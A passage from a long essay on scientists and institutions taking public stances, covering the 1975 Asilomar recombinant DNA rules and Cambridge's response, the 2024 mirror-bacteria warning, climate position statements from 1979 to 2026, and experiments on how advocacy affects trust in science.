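| High | Making the most virulent human microbes resistant to more drugs | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste |

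Researchers were still to hold off on experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins, and on batches of more than ten litres that could make something harmful.

On the last morning only four or five people raised their hands against the draft. They included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who feared that the recommendations would become law. Cohen objected to endorsing something without seeing its final wording. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, wanted more caution and had written a one-man minority report arguing that work with animal viruses should wait for safer carriers. Anderson voted in favour but said that spring that most of those present were "a bunch of innocents abroad". The participants therefore agreed less about the danger than the vote suggested,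 though they did agree that work should resume under rules.

The NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the draft as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three biological levels, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

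### Why the halt held

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number" of people could do the experiments in 1974, which made it possible to keep things more or less under control. Many of these people already knew one another from the same conferences.

They also depended on the same funder, the NIH, which paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold grants from anyone who broke the moratorium. French scientists had less choice about joining, because their government's research agency imposed a similar halt through its own grants that summer.

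The request was easy to follow. Berg's committee named two types of experiment, so biologists and their rivals could tell whether a planned experiment was covered. The request was for a delay, with a meeting already promised, and it did not affect most molecular biology. A scientist who complied lost some months but did not fall behind competitors who were waiting too. The signatories were also giving up work of their own; Baltimore set aside polio studies that used the technique. Colleagues could accuse them of being too cautious but hardly of trying to hold back a rival field, at least once Cohen and Boyer had signed.

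These conditions did not last. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. The NIH could not withdraw funding from a company that had never received any. If Berg's committee had written its letter five years later, it would have needed investors' agreement or a law to halt the research.

### Cambridge and Harvard

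The scientists had not foreseen how the public would react. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who openly disliked Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory "such as a Frankenstein". Bob Neer, a resident who later helped regulate the city's biotechnology companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people had taken the scientists' earlier restraint as an admission that the research was dangerous.

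After a second hearing in July, the council voted five to four for a three-month halt, which it later extended by four months. The halt covered only P3 and P4 experiments, which Science for the People complained about in its *Current Opinion* (1976). The activists also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers for both sides.

The city then appointed a review board of residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. None had done biological research. They visited laboratories, watched a debate between Baltimore and the Harvard biologist George Wald, who opposed the work, and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. They unanimously recommended allowing the research. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council rejected Vellucci's total ban in February 1977, and that one councillor said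 scientists shut out of their laboratories would only "do it in their basements in Belmont". The council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. It made the NIH guidelines local law, banned anything riskier than P3 work with EK2 bacteria, and set fines of $200 a day.

Harvard was now a party to the dispute. Its professors complained that researchers in California had beaten them to a discovery because of the halt, and its administrators lobbied Congress for a federal law that would override stricter local laws. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* that Harvard and two other universities formed a group, Friends of DNA, whose representative registered as a lobbyist. When an amendment weakened the override, Harvard withdrew its support for the bill, and a congressman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill.

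A neutrality policy would have allowed this, since the mission exception covers threats to a university's research. But Harvard had money and discoveries at stake, so people in Cambridge had good reason to treat its safety assurances as coming from an applicant seeking permission. Wald also told Chira that some professors who supported the public's right to check the research had kept quiet while the administration lobbied. Wald was not a neutral witness, and he did not name the professors. Still, he described an official position that discouraged dissent, and FIRE's case for neutrality includes few such examples.

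The episode took up scientists' time, but evidence of a lasting loss of trust is harder to find. After the residents questioned both sides themselves, they accepted most of the scientists' own rules. Eight other cities and two states passed laws on DNA research. Biogen, a genetic engineering company, opened its first American facility in Cambridge in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there.

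### Congress, Watson's regret and looser rules

Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978. The best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to regulate and license laboratories. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes a letter in which Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". He spent much of his time travelling to hearings instead of doing research.

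Not all the scientists opposed legislation. Singer, who had co-signed the first letter to the academy, wrote in March 1977 that the country needed a federal law to extend the guidelines to work the NIH did not fund and to prevent a tangle of state and local rules. But Kennedy dropped his own bill under pressure from scientists, and none of the other bills passed.

Watson came to regret the moratorium, calling it "a silly emotional response" and, in 1977, a "tactical mistake". He had been more worried about the risks in 1973. At a meeting on laboratory hazards that year, a colleague suggested that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths, and Watson replied that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the experiments.

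By early 1978 Berg had counted more than 250 studies using the technique, with no sign of harm. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had also concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into the cause of an epidemic. The NIH loosened its rules at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, objected that the agency had no programme to measure the risks and was hurrying to finish the changes before Congress acted. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals predated the bills. King had a point about the evidence, because a good record under strict containment does not prove that an experiment is safe without it. But decades of work under looser rules have produced no known outbreak.

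Watson was right that the letter had brought trouble and that the feared diseases never came. But nobody could have known in 1974 that they wouldn't come, and the trouble might have happened without the letter. The technique was no secret, and Wald and King would probably have opposed Harvard's laboratory anyway. The Cambridge board would then have had no national rules to adopt, and Vellucci's ban might have looked more attractive. Baltimore later said that things "would have been a lot worse" if the scientists had kept quiet. That can't be tested, but what happened in Cambridge makes it plausible. Berg refused to say in 1977 whether he would do it again, but he was proud of it in old age.

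### A narrow agenda

Critics object mainly to who wrote the rules and what they left out. The Asilomar statement deals with accidents and does not discuss biological weapons or whether anyone should alter human genes. The organisers knew about these questions. Berg had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of genetics. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, participants had discussed the ethics of genetic engineering at the 1973 meeting on hazards, which Berg also organised. The organisers deliberately kept the subject off the 1975 agenda.

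The organisers also kept most other people out. On the third day participants received an open letter in which members of Science for the People, some of them molecular biologists, demanded that the moratorium continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh risks against benefits, because that was "a social decision". The historian Sheldon Krimsky later argued that the organisers should have asked health bodies for nominations and brought in environmental and workplace-safety groups.

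The usual defence is that a wider agenda would have produced no agreement. Krimsky himself conceded, in a passage that Fredrickson cites, that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues. The course of the conference supports this defence. Participants with broadly similar training argued until the lunch bell over which experiments belonged at which level, and they could hardly have settled questions about altering human heredity in the same four days. Biological weapons also had a separate forum, since the treaty banning them came into force a month later.

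This justifies the short agenda better than it justifies the choice of participants. The Cambridge board, made up entirely of outsiders, reached a unanimous and workable answer to much the same safety question. It had several months and a set of rules to start from, among other advantages, but it is still evidence that the public could have taken part at Asilomar without wrecking the result. Capron's objection also stands. Estimating how likely a microbe is to escape is a matter for experts, but deciding how small that chance must be before work goes ahead is a value judgement, and at Asilomar the people who wanted to do the work made it.

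### Reassessments in 2025

Asilomar has become a model for other fields, and AI researchers met there in 2017 to draw up principles. Scientists still disagreed about its merits on its fiftieth anniversary. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, called Asilomar a "remarkable success story". They thought the fears had been greatly overstated, but credited the guidelines with letting the field learn and adjust. They also noted that institutions with NIH money must still follow them. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that scientists had secured their autonomy in the short run but provoked "reactive distrust" later. Events in Cambridge give this some support, since residents there resented learning of decisions already made. But distrust of science has had many other causes since, so Asilomar's share would be hard to work out.

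In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar, including artists, social scientists and representatives of indigenous organisations. They discussed weapons, AI and many other subjects that the 1975 meeting had avoided, and produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10 per cent of those voting. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 had made commitments about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules, whereas those who signed an entreaty were asking other people to act. The organisers had answered the old complaint about exclusion, but the entreaties gave regulators much less to adopt. Imperiale had come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones with a say, but found it hard to imagine another meeting like that of 1975, because the tools have become cheap and widespread.

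### The warning against mirror life

Two months earlier, 38 scientists had warned against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody yet had the tools to make. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and every known organism builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that many of its natural predators could not attack it. It could then spread through ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence of safety emerged, that funders not fund attempts, and that governments consider new laws. They wanted no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules that might make useful medicines.

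As in 1974, some of the signatories were warning against work they had wanted to do themselves. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that members of the group had spent years working towards the technology, which they estimated was 10 to 30 years away. The group published a long technical report with the warning so that other scientists could check its reasoning.

The 38 people who proposed prohibiting the creation of mirror bacteria had less to give up than Berg's committee, since nobody could yet make one and they could name few benefits that would be lost. But their prohibition has no end date and must hold as the methods get easier. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, but all signed as individuals, so no academy backed their recommendations as one had backed Berg's. They also included the public in the discussion from the start and asked for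 legislation, which Lederberg had warned against at Asilomar.

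## Climate change: position statements and the members who objected, 1979 to 2026

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences told the White House how much the planet would probably warm, and left politicians to decide what to do. By 2007 many academies and scientific societies were telling governments to cut emissions. Some members objected, often to a single word or phrase, and three societies eventually rewrote what they had published.

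### From Charney's estimate to joint statements

President Jimmy Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences for a concise, objective summary of what scientists knew about carbon dioxide and climate. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, met in July 1979 at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. In their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), they estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would most probably warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They relied mainly on computer models from two research groups and allowed a wide margin of error for things the models handled badly, such as clouds. They also expected the oceans to absorb heat and delay the warming, perhaps for decades.

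At the time, the world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century, according to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019). The estimate has nevertheless held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

Charney's group wrote an assessment and recommended no policy, though the foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Congress then ordered a fuller study, which the Academy published in 1983. Its chairman, the physicist William Nierenberg, accepted Charney's range but saw cause for concern, not panic, and the panel favoured more research over early limits on emissions. The Academy's two panels therefore agreed on the range but left readers with quite different ideas of what to do. Historians disagree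 about whether Nierenberg, who soon helped Frederick Seitz found the George C. Marshall Institute, played down the danger.

The academies began recommending policy together in May 2001, two months after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. The Royal Society and more than a dozen other academies endorsed the IPCC's findings and called ratifying the treaty a "small but essential first step". The US academy did not sign. The White House had just sent it a list of questions about climate science, and the academy replied in June that human activity was probably responsible for most of the recent warming, though much remained uncertain.

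The US National Academy of Sciences did sign in June 2005, when the academies of the G8 countries, Brazil, China and India wrote that the science was "sufficiently clear to justify nations taking prompt action". The academies had negotiated every word of the statement, which did not criticise any government. But the Royal Society's president, Robert May, also issued a press release that called American policy "misguided" and quoted a 1992 report by the US academy against the Bush administration. Bruce Alberts, the US academy's president, complained to May that the press release misrepresented the report and spoiled much of the careful work on the joint statement.

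### "Incontrovertible"

The council of the American Physical Society (APS) adopted a statement on climate change in November 2007. The statement includes the sentence "The evidence is incontrovertible: Global warming is occurring." The council also predicted significant disruption if nobody acted and called for immediate cuts in emissions.

The word "incontrovertible" applied only to the claim that the world was warming, for which the evidence was very strong. But it appeared next to a prediction and a policy recommendation, neither of which could be incontrovertible, and a hurried reader could easily think it applied to all three.

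In May 2009 Robert Austin, a member of the American Physical Society (APS) council, moved to change the society's climate change statement substantially, according to APS News' *Panel Prepares to Weigh APS Members' Input on Climate Change Commentary* (2010). About 160 current and former members petitioned to replace it with one that described recent temperature changes as "neither exceptional nor persistent". A committee led by Daniel Kleppner of MIT advised against the replacement, and the council rejected it by a large majority, according to Newswise's *APS council overwhelmingly rejects proposal to replace society's current climate change statement*. The committee did want the society to review the existing statement's "clarity and tone".

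The society emailed a draft commentary to all its members and asked for their views. In April 2010 the council attached the final 743-word version to the 159-word statement it explained, according to Physics Today's *APS clarifies its statement on climate change* (2010). The drafters acknowledged that scientists rarely use the word "incontrovertible", because science works by questioning accepted ideas, but the council left the word in the statement.

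Harold Lewis, a retired physicist at Santa Barbara who had led the American Physical Society's study of reactor safety in the 1970s, resigned in October 2010 after 67 years as a member. In a letter to the society's president, he called global warming "the greatest and most successful pseudoscientific fraud" he had seen in his long career. He alleged that research money had corrupted physicists and that the society had obstructed a petition for a new members' group on the physics of climate. The society denied that money had influenced its position, and later set up the group. Ivar Giaever, a Nobel laureate, resigned in September 2011 over the society's use of the word "incontrovertible". He wrote that members could discuss whether the mass of the proton changes over time, "but the evidence of global warming is incontrovertible?"

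Lewis alleged fraud but did not show that any had occurred. Giaever's objection to the word "incontrovertible" was fair, because a society of physicists should not declare an observation beyond question, but it gave no reason to doubt the observation.

The society began another review of the statement in 2014 by having physicists question six climate scientists, three of them well-known critics of mainstream conclusions. An April 2015 draft dropped "incontrovertible" and called climate change "a critical issue" that risked significant disruption, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Battle over the Meaning of "Incontrovertible" in Global Warming Fight*. In the final version, adopted that November, the council called natural variability significant but said human influences had had "an increasingly dominant effect" on warming since the mid-twentieth century. The new text repeated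 the call for lower emissions. It was milder in tone than the 2007 statement but more definite about the cause, because the 2007 council had not said how much of the warming people had caused. In 2021, Inside Climate News described the 2015 statement as hedged.

The society had about 48,000 members when Lewis left and more than 50,000 a few years later. Opponents of climate policy cited the two resignations for years, but few other physicists seem to have resigned in protest.

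### Forty-three fellows of the Royal Society

The Royal Society published a guide, *Climate Change Controversies*, in 2007. It consisted of replies to a series of "misleading arguments", as shown in Seafriends' *Climate change controversies*, a copy with hostile annotations. The guide's introduction referred to people who "seek to distort and undermine the science of climate change".

In 2010, 43 fellows, about 3 per cent of the fellowship, signed a letter complaining that this guide and some of Robert May's comments oversimplified the subject. Neither the society nor the signatories had released the letter or the names by the end of May, according to *Royal Society to Update Its Guide to Climate Change Science* (2010), so outsiders could not judge whether the complaint was sound. The society's president, Martin Rees, attributed the decision to write a new guide to "exaggeration and misleading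 information" in the public debate and did not mention the letter. He promised to set out what scientists knew, what they thought they knew and what they did not yet understand well (Royal Society, 2010).

The Royal Society published its new guide, *Climate change*, on 30 September 2010. A working group under the society's vice-president, John Pethica, wrote it, and the society's council approved it. *Climate change* sorts the science into three groups: what is well established, what most scientists accept but still debate, and what remains substantially uncertain, such as the melting of the great ice sheets. It discusses only the causes of climate change and leaves out the effects.

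The Royal Society's revised guide kept the main finding. Johnston, in *Royal Society releases new guide to climate change*, found its tone "more measured" but quoted its conclusion that there was "strong evidence" that human activity had largely caused the last half-century's warming. Anthony Kelly, one of the 43 who had objected, nevertheless said that the guide had "gone a long way to meeting our concerns", according to *Royal Society issues new climate change guide that admits there are 'uncertainties'* (2016). Kelly advised the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank sceptical of climate policy, whose director also welcomed the revision.

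People with such views could accept the new guide, which suggests that the old one had needlessly annoyed them. The change did the society little harm. Some newspapers presented the new guide as an admission, but no wave of resignations followed, and in 2014 the society published another guide jointly with the US academy. If the society had sorted the evidence by certainty in 2007, newspapers would have had no retreat to report. The episode also shows that a small number of fellows can get a response, and only one fewer signed the letter about AI in September 2026.

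### The petroleum geologists change their minds

Many members of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) explore for oil and gas. In 1999 its leaders declared that projected warming would "fall well within documented natural variations in past climate", according to AAPG Explorer's *Members can view climate card online*. Lee Gerhard defended the statement in AAPG's *Committee to study climate fact sheet*. He agreed that it was "dramatically different" from those of all other professional societies, but maintained that the association had researched it thoroughly and involved its members.

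In 2006 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) gave its journalism award to Michael Crichton, whose novel *State of Fear* portrays global warming as a scare promoted by environmentalists. The American Quaternary Association, whose members study the ice ages, protested that the AAPG "stands alone among scientific societies" in denying human effects on the climate, according to WellWiki's *American Association of Petroleum Geologists*.

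Members were also complaining. The association's president, Lee Billingsley, wrote in a column reproduced in Rabett's *Birthing a mouse is hard* (2007) that climate and a plan to change the membership fees filled the president's mail. Members had threatened to leave over each, and Billingsley had heard that some had already left over climate. In January 2007 Billingsley appointed seven members to draft a new statement. The executive committee posted the draft online in May, received 93 responses and then approved a final text, according to AAPG Explorer's *Climate statement prompted changes*.

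In the new statement, the association acknowledged that its members disagreed about how far carbon dioxide from human activity was responsible for warming. It also weakened its 1999 claim that projected warming fell within natural variation, writing only that it "could fall within" it. The association also adopted written rules for making statements. In 2010 it closed its climate change committee, and its leaders explained that the subject was peripheral to petroleum geology and that the association "does not have credibility in that field". They later consulted members again and adopted another statement.

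The AAPG is the only one of the three whose leader publicly reported losing members over its position on climate, though Billingsley gave no number, and membership depends heavily on the oil business. It is also the only one that had contradicted the main scientific assessments. Grist's *More on statements by scientific organizations* uses the case to answer the charge that small cliques write societies' statements, since AAPG members overturned a statement that many of them rejected. However, they took eight years to do so and succeeded only after outsiders had embarrassed the association, and members who disagree only mildly with a statement may never try to change it.

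### Universities declare an emergency

In July 2019 a group of education networks published a letter declaring a climate emergency. The networks that signed had more than 7,000 universities and colleges as members, but far fewer institutions signed for themselves. News reports often said that 7,000 universities had declared the emergency, but membership of a network for greener campuses does not show that a university's governing body voted for the declaration.

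The signatories promised more research and training on climate change, carbon neutrality by 2030 or at the latest 2050, and more teaching about the environment. All three promises concern what a university does itself, so even a cautious university could have made them without going far beyond its own business, and only the use of the word "emergency" went further.

Some universities followed up with detailed plans. By late 2021 more than a thousand universities and colleges had joined Race to Zero, a United Nations campaign for net-zero emissions. Hundreds of American colleges had made similar promises as early as 2007, but nobody has compared the emissions of signatories with those of similar universities that did not sign. The University of California, which joined the declaration, had already promised in 2013 to become carbon neutral by 2025. In 2023 it dropped that target, which would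 have required buying large amounts of carbon offsets, and aimed instead to cut its own emissions by 90 per cent by 2045. The new plan may well be more honest, but it is slower than one would expect in an emergency.

Students often took more interest in their university's investments than in its statements. Harvard's president, Drew Faust, refused in 2013 to sell fossil-fuel shares and called the endowment "a resource, not an instrument to impel social or political change". Harvard had acted against this principle in 1990, when it sold its tobacco shares. In 2021 Faust's successor, Lawrence Bacow, announced that Harvard no longer invested directly in companies that explore for fossil fuels and did not intend to, but he avoided the word "divest". The University of California's investment managers said in 2019 that they were selling because fossil-fuel assets were a financial risk. This reasoning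 would have satisfied George Stigler, the member of the Kalven committee who wanted universities to invest without promoting moral or political values. It also lets a university sell the shares its critics object to without accepting their argument.

Divestment probably had little direct effect on the companies. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that divestment on the scale seen so far barely changes a company's cost of raising money, because other investors buy the shares. Campaigners reply that they wanted to make the industry less respectable. Divestment may have done that, but the effect is very hard to measure.

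### What judges and regulators used

Assessments have clearly affected American law. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and the majority quoted Charney's report, including its warning against waiting. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had earlier refused to regulate these gases, partly by citing the uncertainties in the US Academy's 2001 report. Both sides drew on the Academy's work, and its careful qualifications helped the EPA argue against regulation.

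After the ruling, the EPA had to decide whether the gases endangered people. In 2009 it found that they did, and this endangerment finding became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. The agency relied mainly on reports by the IPCC, the US government's climate research programme and the Academy's research council. Industry groups and several states sued, arguing that the EPA had handed its judgement to these bodies. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2012 and upheld the finding.

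A law that depended on a society's position statement is much harder to find. Bush did not return to the Kyoto Protocol after the academies' appeal of 2001. The G8 leaders discussed climate change in 2005, but Tony Blair, the host, had chosen the subject long before the academies wrote. Position statements may have worked indirectly, by letting politicians and journalists say that scientists agreed. Psychologists have since tested whether hearing this changes people's minds, but their experiments can't show whether it changed a vote in Congress.

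### The National Academies' study of 2025

On 29 July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind the endangerment finding, relying heavily on a report that the Department of Energy had commissioned from five researchers who doubted mainstream conclusions. Nine days later the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine announced a quick review of the evidence gathered since 2009.

No agency had asked the National Academies to review the science behind the endangerment finding. The Academies usually study what the government or Congress requests, so paying for the review themselves was a departure, as the Society of Environmental Journalists' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* noted. Two of the National Academy of Sciences' own funds covered the cost. A committee under Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton, considered more than 200 public comments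 and finished in six weeks, compared with 13 months for the surgeon general's committee on smoking.

The committee concluded that the 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and now had stronger evidence behind it (National Academies, 2025). It called the evidence that greenhouse gases harm Americans "beyond scientific dispute", a phrase close in meaning to the word the physicists had dropped ten years earlier. The committee did not tell the EPA what to do, but Tilghman said the aim was to inform the agency's decision. A self-initiated study timed for a deadline is closer to taking a position than an ordinary assessment.

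The EPA repealed the finding anyway on 12 February 2026, along with its limits on vehicles' greenhouse gases. According to *House Republicans target National Academies climate report* (Guillén, 2026), the agency stopped attacking the science and argued instead that it had no legal authority to regulate the gases, and that doing so would be futile because the problem is global. The Academies' report may have contributed to this change of argument, though it did not prevent the repeal. A court case may also have contributed. In a motion quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), the states and groups now suing the agency point out that a federal judge found that the five researchers' group had broken transparency laws. Many climate scientists had also published criticisms of the group's work, which may have had an effect too.

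Opponents began suing within a week, and a coalition that included Massachusetts and California joined them in March. Environmental and health groups also challenged the procedure, Chemnick (2026) reported in June in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*. The appeals court had not ruled by 19 November, according to Jones (2026) in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*. Because the EPA now relies on legal arguments, the judges could decide the case without saying much about the Academies' evidence.

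### Congress and the Academies' money

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation into the National Academy of Sciences two weeks before its report appeared. In the committee's *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA* (2025), he called the report "a blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump Administration" and argued that Congress had founded the Academy to advise the government when asked. The 1863 charter requires the Academy to answer the government's questions but does not prohibit it from starting its own studies.

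The Academies handed over nearly 1,500 pages. Comer (2026) threatened in a letter to compel them to produce more, and quoted an internal funding request that listed "the Courts" and Congress among the intended readers. The letter also quoted an email that Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, sent to a donor a week before the Academies announced the study. In it, she described the Energy Department's report as the work of "a handful of climate deniers".

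Some of the accusations are weak. Comer argues that the Academies had decided the result in advance because they called the evidence "beyond scientific dispute" when they announced the review, but Comer's own footnote shows that the phrase comes from the press release for the finished report. Comer also objects that the Academies kept the scientist Inez Fung off the committee because of possible bias but then used her as a reviewer. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because reviewers comment on a draft but do not decide its conclusions.

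A better criticism concerns the choice of committee members. Staff had promised to leave out people with strong public positions that might look political, yet Comer found that many members had publicly taken positions in line with the report's conclusions. Climate experts who had never said that emissions are harmful would be hard to find, but the surgeon general faced a similar difficulty in 1962 and let the cigarette companies reject candidates. The Academies gave their opponents no such role, and could hardly have done so in six weeks.

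A separate dispute did more obvious damage. The Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, which trains judges, publish a manual on scientific evidence, and the December 2025 edition included its first chapter on climate. After 27 Republican attorneys general complained that the chapter favoured people suing oil companies, the center removed it, but McNutt kept it on the Academies' website. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, reports that more than 40 per cent of the text in the chapter's sections on extreme weather was copied or lightly reworded from an article led by a lawyer whose firm represents most of the cities and counties suing those companies. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, the chapter's named authors, have denied that they favoured litigation for political ends. Judges should have been told where the text came from, even if every sentence is correct.

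In July 2026 President Trump ordered officials to consider cutting off federal money to the National Academies, according to *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026). Three weeks later the Academies took the disputed climate science chapter offline and announced an independent review of how they had produced it. They insisted that the review was not about "the validity of climate science" (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*).

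The Academies had already lost more than 50 federal contracts by late 2025 and cut the staff of their research council from 1,200 to 1,000. The council's spending fell by 8 per cent that year, according to Zhang's *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (2026). The administration was cancelling science grants of many kinds, so most of this cannot be blamed on the climate report. Donations to the National Academy of Sciences rose that year, and it ended 2025 with a small surplus. The politicians' attacks are not evidence that the public lost confidence in the Academies, since Republicans' trust in scientists had been falling for years before the report.

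Silence might not have protected the Academies either. Randy Schekman, a Nobel laureate who chairs another of their studies, told Zhang that their leaders had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid provoking the administration, but that this had done nothing to limit the attacks.

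## What experiments and surveys show about credibility, 2012 to 2026

Nobody can tell from the complaints, resignations and budget threats that followed earlier statements how many other people came to trust the institutions less. Over the past decade or so, psychologists and economists have tried to measure this loss of trust by showing people a statement and asking how much they trust whoever made it. The researchers choose at random who sees which statement, so they can attribute any sizeable difference between the groups to the statement. Nobody could make such a comparison for the physicists' report on missile defence or the Royal Society's climate guide.

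Researchers often report such effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 of a standard deviation is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Scientists who argue for a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. As one of them explained in The Conversation, more than 1,200 American adults read the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy. Readers found Wilson about equally credible in five versions and less credible in the one that called for more nuclear power stations. His credibility did not fall when he called for limits on power stations' carbon dioxide emissions, an equally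 specific policy. No version changed people's trust in climate scientists as a group.

Which policy Wilson favoured therefore seems to have mattered more than how strongly he argued. But only about 200 people read each version, so the experiment would often have missed a loss of credibility smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned that scientists should not mistake them for "a green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

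*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment with a similar result. Climate scientists who suggested education campaigns in opinion pieces gained credibility compared with scientists who only gave information. The gain disappeared when they recommended regulation.

In 2024 Thürmer and colleagues showed 491 Americans profiles of two environmental scientists, an activist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another who gave public lectures and talked to the media. Readers rated the activist slightly less competent, at 5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale (0.15 standard deviations), but agreed with both scientists about equally. In 2025 the team tested a stronger form of activism on 636 people, describing a scientist who had been arrested while trying to block trains carrying plastic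 goods or gas. Readers' confidence in this scientist's findings averaged 6.71 out of 10, against 8.15 for a colleague who stuck to research and teaching, a medium effect of 0.54 standard deviations. Trust in other scientists working on the same subject fell by 0.25.

The second experiment probably overstates the loss of credibility. The colleague in the comparison organised a lecture series and openly answered students' questions with "evidence-based information", so some of the gap may reflect how admirable this person sounded. Every participant also read about both scientists, which made the contrast hard to miss. An earlier experiment by another researcher used a similar story of an arrest and found no loss of credibility, though its participants were mostly left-leaning college students.

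Activism may achieve little in return. Thürmer and colleagues cite a large experiment on protests against oil and gas drilling, in which scientists' support for the protests did little to increase readers' support for climate policies.

### Taking sides in an election

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In an experiment the following summer, reported in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement, including its criticism of Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Effects below are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

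| Outcome | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85* | +0.11* |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63* | +0.05 |
| Reader asks for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29* | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13* | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16* | +0.02 |
| Biden would have handled COVID better in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

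Trump supporters who read about the endorsement lost a great deal of trust in the journal, while trust on the other side rose very little. Hardly anyone changed their opinion of the candidates. The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37 per cent asked for the article on how well vaccines worked against new variants. The share was 14 points lower among those who had.

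Zhang had asked participants beforehand how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who considered it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. They were apparently learning something about the journal and not just reacting to a reminder of the election. If so, a body known for staying out of politics stands to lose more trust the first time it takes a side.

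The experiment shows that an endorsement can damage trust, but not how much damage this one did, since most Trump supporters probably never saw it. Zhang measured trust within minutes and did not check later whether it recovered. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the criticism that came with it. The damage had limits, because readers who had seen the endorsement were about as willing as others to believe a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming.

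Other researchers have found effects in the same direction. A team that showed people partisan statements by scientific publications in 2020 reported in The Conversation a small but significant fall in trust in science, mostly among conservatives. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke describes a paper with three such experiments. Some participants read only a neutral account of a journal's history and mission, while others also read excerpts from its endorsement of a presidential candidate. Those who read the excerpts were more likely to think scientists' personal values shape their findings.

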